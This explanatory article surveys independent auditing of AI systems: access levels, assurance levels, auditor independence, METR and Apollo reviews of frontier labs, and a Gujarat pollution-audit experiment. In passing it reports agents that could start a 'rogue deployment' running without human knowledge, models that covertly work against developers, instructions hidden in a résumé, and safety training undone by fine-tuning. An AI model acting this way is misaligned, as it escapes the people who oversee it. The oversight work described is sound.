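# Independent auditing of AI systems

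## What an AI audit is

In an independent audit of an AI system, outsiders compare evidence about the system, or the company behind it, with a stated claim or criterion and report a conclusion. The idea comes from older fields such as accounting and aviation. The practice is young in AI, and people use the word "audit" loosely for work by researchers, journalists, consultancies and government institutes on anything from hiring software to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The company or body being audited is called the auditee, and the degree of confidence that the auditor's conclusion justifies is called assurance.

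The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) lists five elements of any such engagement: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, enough appropriate evidence, and a written report. The three parties are the party responsible for the subject matter, the auditor, and the reader who will rely on the report.

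### The parts of an audit in one invented case

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and claims that it selects men and women at similar rates.

"Similar" is too vague to check. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) drew on their own audits of hiring tools and called for criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. The company could commit to a lower selection rate that is at least 80% of the higher one over six months. If it then published results showing that the software put forward 360 of 1,200 male applicants (30%) and 200 of 800 female applicants (25%), the ratio would be 25 divided by 30, or 0.83, and the claim would seem to hold.

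The auditor asks for the raw application log. It contains 250 people, 50 men and 200 women, whom the company had left out of its count because an early filter rejected them for gaps in their employment before the software scored anyone. With them included, the software selected 360 of 1,250 men (28.8%) and 200 of 1,000 women (20%), and the ratio falls to 0.69. If the company had not logged filtered applications, the auditor could not have found the omission. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses the term *auditability* for the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make an audit possible.

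Accountants use the concept of materiality to decide which discrepancies belong in the conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, explains the concept. A misstatement is any difference, including an omission, between what the auditee reports and what a proper measurement would give. It is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the information. One factor is whether the result misses a threshold, which it clearly does here.

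A smaller error might not matter. Suppose the log had been complete and the auditor had found only that the company recorded five rejected women as selected. The women's selection rate would be 195 of 800, the ratio would be 0.81, and the claim would still hold. A second error of the same size would lower the ratio to 0.79, which is why auditors who follow the standard also consider the combined effect of small errors. The amount of evidence matters too. With only 20 men and 20 women, selecting six men and five women would give the same ratio of 0.83, but selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.67.

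The auditor concludes that the claim was false for these six months. The report gives the criterion, the period, the software version and the evidence. Its reader might be an employer deciding whether to buy the software. That employer would have learned nothing from a pass about race or age, or about whether the software picks good workers. Readers often expect more from an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in financial auditing, the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more modest mandate.

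The auditor in this case checked the company's own measurement. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, and contrast it with direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. They prefer indirect verification for their own framework, partly because people who have run a test are badly placed to judge how rigorous it was. They grant that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. The invented case illustrates that risk, since an auditor who had read only the company's summary would have passed it.

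### Evaluations, red-teaming, certification and monitoring

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Bogen (2025) found that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. These activities are easier to tell apart by what each one produces.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it produces a measurement. Someone who runs 1,000 made-up résumés through the hiring software and records the scores has evaluated it. The scores become audit evidence once an auditor sets them against the 80% criterion and reports what follows. (Some writers, Brundage and colleagues among them, use "evaluation" more widely, for any measurement of a system or the organisation that runs it.)

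Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Bogen distinguishes two aims. To discover harms nobody foresaw, a company needs a broad group of testers who are free to choose what to try. To find out whether a particular safeguard works, it may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A red team might, for example, hide instructions to the software inside a résumé. If the software follows them, the team has found a real weakness, but a failed attempt would not show that the company's claim about men and women is true.

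Certification is the decision to grant a certificate or mark, usually based on tests or an audit. An audit can also end in a critical report and no certificate. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Monitoring takes place while the system runs, for example through a weekly calculation of the selection ratio with an alarm at 0.80, and can show that an earlier audit conclusion no longer holds. Lam and colleagues distinguish risk and impact assessments from audits because the assessments end in an open list of risks, while the kind of audit they describe ends in a pass or a fail.

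Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that cover not just the model but how a system's components and surroundings work together. They took three conditions for auditing from aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the possible fault, so that a possible fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. The documents fell well short of traditional expectations of an audit, and 65.5% of them conceptualised or proposed an audit approach without applying an existing one.

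### Who conducts an audit, and what they can see

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so. Customers and others with an interest in the organisation conduct second-party audits, as when an employer tests hiring software before buying it. Third-party auditors are independent of the organisation and of its customers and business partners, and ISO includes both certification bodies and government agencies in this group. Internal auditors can claim some independence if they are not responsible for the activity they examine, but they still answer to the organisation's management.

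Outsiders may work with or without the auditee's cooperation. A cooperating company can hand over logs and documents and let staff be interviewed. Without cooperation, researchers and journalists test what they can reach, often a public website, and publish what they find. An investigator who systematically tests a company's public claim and reports a conclusion has met the definition of an audit, though with narrower evidence, and some of the best-known audits in the field were of this kind. Lam and colleagues follow earlier writers in holding that such work is not an audit in the conventional sense because the investigator lacks adequate access, but that seems too strict.

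Three terms describe how much of a system an auditor sees:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the internals, such as the model's written intermediate reasoning or the raw scores from which it computes its output probabilities.
- **White-box access** opens everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

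### Where AI audits came from

The first audits of algorithms drew more on civil-rights research than on accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as "Emily" and "Lakisha", and compare the responses.

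In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their opening example was SABRE, a flight-reservation system owned by American Airlines, which had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered that the ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked. The paper described five audit designs: read the code, question users about what they see, send automated queries, create fake accounts run by software, or recruit large numbers of people as testers. The authors thought the last was the most promising. They doubted that code alone would reveal much, since no programmer writes a line that orders illegal discrimination, and the harm may appear only when the program runs on particular data. They also expected companies to resist, because an algorithm audit would usually single out one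 powerful company, whereas the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

Outside audits, especially those of commercial face-analysis systems, drew attention, but they tended to come after a product had already harmed people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), whose authors mostly worked at Google, therefore proposed an internal audit for use before launch. A dedicated team of employees checks a product during development against the company's declared principles, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. Employees can inspect training data and intermediate versions of a model that outsiders never see. Raji, Smart and colleagues did not intend this to replace outside scrutiny, and they hoped that the documents from an internal audit would give third parties something to work from.

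Both proposals were for audits of a single algorithm or product, and neither was designed for today's general-purpose models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for audits of whole companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They argue that risk also comes from computing hardware, company decision-making, and models used only internally. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot could miss a theft of the model's weights, or a safety team under pressure to approve a release early. Because such audits would differ greatly in depth, they also proposed a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. They reported that no full audit of this kind existed as of December 2025, although they counted a review by the evaluation group METR of a risk report from the AI company Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest level.

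Many more proposals have appeared since then. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, lists proposals for private organisations to certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outsiders working inside AI companies.

### The argument for outside audits

The case for independent auditing rests on three premises. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that developers know far more about their systems than the public does. They have the training records, the internal test results and the minutes of the meetings where they approved a release, while outsiders have only the finished product and what the company publishes about it. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports companies publish alongside new models often left out details of method, and that some companies did not name their outside testers.

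Developers also have reasons to report favourably, because they compete on speed and market position while deciding whether their own product is too risky to sell. This can distort a report even if nobody lies. The hiring company may have left out the 250 filtered applicants because no one there thought of the filter as part of the software, and no one had a motive to look again. The evidence that such incentives matter comes largely from other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves. Such cases show that self-assessment can fail disastrously, but not how often AI companies report their results too favourably.

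The third premise is that developers cannot publish everything. Some of the evidence is trade secrets or users' data, and some would help attackers. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote, Reddit had made all its code public except one piece, which it kept secret because spammers could have used it to rig the voting.

If all three hold, the public needs someone who can see the confidential evidence, has no stake in the result and will report a conclusion. That doesn't mean such people exist. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, and both collapsed in scandal. CDT warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The argument for auditing therefore depends on how independent and skilled the auditors are, and how much access they get.

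Public disclosure might cost less than an audit, but it cannot fully replace one. It is nearly enough for some claims, and the hiring company could publish its selection rates without giving away any secret. But it did publish them, and the 0.83 was wrong. The error showed up only in a log full of applicants' personal details, which the company could hardly post online. Brundage and colleagues make the same point more generally: a reader of published results cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld the bad ones. They still want more disclosure, as a base for auditors to build on.

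Government testing is the more serious alternative to private auditing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt slowly to new kinds of model, and would gain too much power over AI if they alone did the checking. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. Several of the authors work for organisations that test models or certify products, such as Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, which could gain business from a private market. A well-funded agency under good oversight might also partly meet their objections about capacity and the concentration of power. In ISO's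 terms a government agency is also a third-party auditor, so both sides support outside examination but disagree about who should do it.

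## What auditors are allowed to see, and how much assurance follows

An auditor's conclusion can be no stronger than the evidence it sees, whether the auditor is a government agency or a private firm. For example, an AI company's claim that its new model cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks is harder to audit than the hiring company's 80% ratio, because the claim covers every prompt anyone could type.

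*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full account of how access limits what an auditor can conclude. It added a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. This category covers the code, training data, documents and internal test results that surround a model.

### From outputs to staff interviews

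An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can set it hacking tasks and count the successes. Frequent success would refute a claim that the model is poor at hacking, but failure proves much less. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for that mix of tasks and prompts. A hacker who words the request better may succeed far more often. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says black-box results warrant low confidence partly because nobody can efficiently sample so many possible inputs, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill in getting the model to show its ability.

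A black-box auditor also cannot tell why an attempt failed. The model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards helps separate these cases. If that version fails too, the company's claim does not depend on refusals and filters. If it succeeds, the claim depends on those safeguards, and the auditor has to test them.

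The model's raw scores, called logits, can reveal a correct answer that sampling misses. If the model gives the right next step in an attack a 4% probability, ten sampled answers will all miss it about two-thirds of the time, but an auditor with the logits can see it immediately. The model's written reasoning traces may show whether it didn't know a technique or chose not to use it, but they are not a full record of its computation. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning, and a trace could mislead in the same way.

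An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. These searches find strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples, so tests of the released version reveal little about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

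White-box access also lets an auditor look for the knowledge itself. Casper and colleagues imagine a chatbot suspected of pandering to users' politics. Black-box testers could only collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the internals could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier cannot do it, the model probably does not register the user's politics and so cannot tailor its answers to them. (The classifier might also be too simple to find the pattern, so even this is not proof.)

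Training data help an auditor work out what a model could have learned and whether the test questions leaked into its training. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. For the cyber claim, finding no attack code in the data would be mildly reassuring, but a model might still assemble an attack from ordinary programming knowledge.

Internal documents let an auditor see which tests the company has already run, and concentrate on others. They also let the auditor compare the company's release rule with the record of the release decision, if one exists. Compute records, which account for how the company used its chips, help the auditor check whether they have seen every model. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter and the declared uses add up to 70, the other 30 may be idle time or an undeclared model. Brundage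 and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take compute claims on trust. In interviews, staff can explain how decisions happen in practice and whether anyone felt pressed to skip a step, though they may be mistaken or may shade their answers out of loyalty or fear.

The names for grades of access are not used consistently. *Expanding External Access* counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access and close substitutes. Brundage and colleagues define logits and reasoning traces as grey-box, yet include both in the "black-box" package for their lowest assurance level. An audit report therefore needs to list what the auditor saw, as Casper and colleagues argued in one of their two main conclusions.

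### Are outputs enough?

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, and that further access depends on the context. With black-box access, auditors can examine the system's own outputs instead of relying on its makers' understanding of it. They can use the same test on models with different internals. Queries are easy to repeat and carry less risk than deeper access.

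The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether hiring software selects men and women at similar rates, an auditor needs the software's decisions and a complete list of applicants, and the weights would add little. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, because the untested inputs then matter as much as the tested ones.

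Their evidence does have a weakness. Gradient-based attacks dominate research on image models, but Casper and colleagues grant that some of the most effective attacks on language models came from people writing prompts, with or without software to guide them. They also grant that nobody had yet thoroughly analyzed a large model's internals. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed as white-box attacks on an openly available model and then worked on the closed ones. This supports the use of white-box methods, but it also means that an auditor can get part of their benefit without the target's weights. Deeper access clearly widens what an auditor can try, but in 2024 it was less certain how much more auditors would find with it.

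Company insiders do not see everything either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that may never arise in controlled tests.

### How far companies have opened up

As far as the public knew in January 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary models had involved little more than querying the models and reading summary documents. Auditors have since been given much more access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how they used and monitored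 AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Tests of public chatbots could not have supported this conclusion because it concerned internal models and the companies' own monitoring.

Auditors who can see the evidence behind a claim can judge how well it supports the claim, even when they agree with the conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative.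 METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

That autumn METR had deeper access, including a private version of Anthropic's next risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

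The timing of access also matters. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, objects that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the most severe risks may arise during that use. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to do embedded work itself, but the argument holds regardless.

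In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let assessors see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and documentation, and talk to the researchers responsible. But assessors receive only "some of the same internal resources" that staff use, and METR's first alignment assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Anthropic already had a METR team working inside the company with roughly that level of access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard for what evaluators should see. Each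 company therefore still negotiates its own arrangement.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors have long had to tell readers how far to rely on an opinion. In a limited-assurance engagement, such as a review of half-year accounts, the accountant reports having found nothing to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers more evidence and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are right in all material respects.

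Brundage and colleagues built their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this distinction. AAL-1 gives limited assurance, and AAL-2, which they label "moderate", corresponds to reasonable assurance. They added two higher levels for cases where a company might be deceiving its auditors, and drew on arms-control treaty verification for the highest. The dates and costs below are their estimates from January 2026.

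| Level | Duration | Typical access (cumulative) | Example conclusion | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, logits, reasoning traces, filters switched on or off, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
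| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, all safeguards removable, samples of logs and training data, compute records, interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
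| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The auditors see all major training runs, and compute records rule out hidden ones above an agreed size | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
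| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, full access for several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Hardware records and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures are rough, and the later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that some other fields would not consider AAL-1 work an audit.

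The cyber claim differs at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor can write that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This statement is worded negatively, like a limited-assurance opinion, and covers one system over a brief period. The auditor has also taken most of the company's statements at face value.

An AAL-2 auditor would have several months to rerun a sample of the company's cyber tests, attack a version without safeguards, and check that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor could then word the conclusion positively: "In our opinion this version, as deployed, cannot reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." The auditor would also need to state the assumptions that the sampled areas were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor.

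At AAL-3, the opinion could cover the whole company instead of one model. The auditor might write that no model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing can reliably assist with such attacks, and that continuous monitoring would detect a new model that could. This conclusion still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At AAL-4, after separate teams had checked tamper-evident logs and made unannounced inspections, the auditors could add that the conclusion holds even if the company tried to deceive them.

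The word "cannot" remains a problem at every assurance level. Higher levels mainly reduce the chance that the company has hidden something. They do less to reveal an ability that nobody, including the company, has found a way to elicit. Fine-tuning the model and studying its internals help, but even an AAL-4 opinion would mean only that the best known methods had failed to produce such attacks.

Actual audits do not fit neatly into the levels. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in having six people, four months and access to researchers. But it examines four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developers, and leaves out most of what Brundage and colleagues want a company-wide audit to cover.

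### Protecting secrets during an audit

The obvious objection to deep access is the risk of leaks. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival could copy the training methods. Auditors who work for several companies might also carry information between them.

Auditors can examine secrets without taking them away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues propose that AI auditors likewise work on the developer's premises, in secure rooms. Brundage and colleagues also propose monitored company laptops and two practices from corporate mergers. A "clean room" is an isolated environment, often digital, for studying sensitive files, and a "clean team" sees those files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest.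 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees already use company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

For remote audits, a company can build an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the model and returns only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one variant, auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. The interface is difficult to design because some seemingly harmless results, such as the model's weights multiplied by the signals passing through them, could let someone reconstruct the model. Secure hardware might eventually protect both sides' secrets, but by January 2026 trials had covered only small systems.

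Auditors can limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it under a codename. Contracts and professional penalties can help enforce these rules.

Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk to roughly what a company already accepts from its own staff. Employees may even be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. The argument is good but incomplete, because a company can dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, and Casper and colleagues themselves doubt that it could enforce those rules as firmly on outside auditors without new law.

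Protection can also interfere with the audit, because the company can watch what the auditor examines on a monitored laptop. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, since it could otherwise prepare the model for them. As a compromise, auditors could read documents on the company's machines and run private tests in an environment that someone else controls, as regulators do for car emissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

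### Documents and the people who wrote them

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. He also wants an audit team to include every role on the development team, because otherwise no one would be qualified to examine some of the developers' work.

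The comparison is exaggerated, since an auditor could find a miscounted survey answer, like the one METR reported, from the records alone. But Chiodo is right about the practical problem. A large company's files are full of abandoned drafts and private abbreviations, and nobody outside the company knows which of them matter. In the cyber case, an engineer might mention that a colleague once got much better results by giving the model different tools. The auditor could then ask for the log of that attempt, which might otherwise have gone unread among thousands of others.

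Brundage and colleagues include interviews at every level, from a few key staff at AAL-1 to everyone relevant at AAL-3. But under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could use the engineer's remark to decide where to look, but would normally have to base its published finding on the log.

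## Who pays and chooses the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may soften a conclusion to please whoever pays for the work or decides whether to rehire them. Nobody can inspect an auditor's motives, but shareholdings, contracts and employment records can reveal conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards, many of them standard in financial auditing, that can be grouped into six conditions.

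### Six conditions of independence

An auditor should own no shares in the company it audits, because anyone whose savings depend on an AI company's value stands to lose money by reporting that its model is dangerous. Direct holdings are easy to check, but indirect ones need a separate rule, since an ordinary index fund may own part of a company that owns part of an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues leave the details of that rule to future work.

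No single client should supply too much of an auditor's income. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm needs at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, and at least seven for a 15% limit. METR names five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An auditor that earned all its income equally from those five would get 20% from each. To meet the 15% limit, it would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, but do not name one.

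The auditor should not also work as a consultant for the company it audits. A firm that had advised the company on its safeguards would be judging its own advice, and it could lose its consulting contract if its verdict were harsh. This condition will matter more as consulting companies such as Accenture enter the field.

People should not move freely between AI companies and their auditors. An auditor who used to work at the company may be reluctant to criticise decisions they took part in, and one who hopes for a job there has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

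Personal ties can't be banned in the same way, so the usual remedy is to disclose them. METR has stated in a report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises the candour of this statement but argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Those rules would generally treat an accountant as conflicted after living with or dating the people under audit. Gyges has a point, since disclosure lets readers discount a report but doesn't remove the personal ties.

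Someone other than the company being audited should choose the auditor. AI companies do not work this way today, since Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which evaluators to give access to.

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

The most obvious safeguard is to pay the auditor the same amount whatever the result. Brundage and colleagues support this but point out that an auditor may still believe future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding.

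Suppose a company pays an auditor $500,000 for an annual audit, whatever the auditor finds. If a favourable report gives the auditor a 90% chance of winning next year's contract and a critical one gives it a 40% chance, the critical report costs it an expected $250,000 in future fees. The company doesn't need to threaten the auditor to create this pressure, because the auditor can work out the likely loss itself.

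There is some evidence of this effect among credit-rating agencies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

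An evaluator that charges nothing can face the same pressure to keep a developer happy, because it needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the exercise. For example, it offered participants the option of a silent exit.

### The Gujarat experiment

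The best test of whether different rules produce more honest audits is a two-year field experiment on factories that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose the right to practise. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–$300). Plants under the ordinary rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile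 plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers drew lots among 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
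- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These "back-checks" covered the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

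To score each auditor's accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings varied. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. An auditor who matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who under-reported pollution scored below zero.

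Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Inventing a reading just below the limit saves the auditor the cost of measuring and spares the plant a penalty, and the result doesn't look suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, and the share the auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher.

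The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate false reports. For particles, auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. This may be the most useful result for AI, where arguments about evaluators are often about whether particular people deserve trust.

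Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. The legal limit was 30. The fall was clear for water pollutants, but the estimate for air was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules enlarge the overall figure, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

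The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300.

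The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules just as accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that this pay contributed. Duflo and colleagues also give good reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, they could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in business even with back-checks or central payment.

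### Which parts would work for AI

The central pool would transfer most easily because it needs only money and an administrator. The other three features would be harder to transfer because the field is small.

Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. These organisations also focus on different risks, with Apollo concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one or two groups can do a particular audit, choosing one at random achieves little. An outside body could still choose among the qualified auditors, which would at least prevent a company from rejecting one for being strict.

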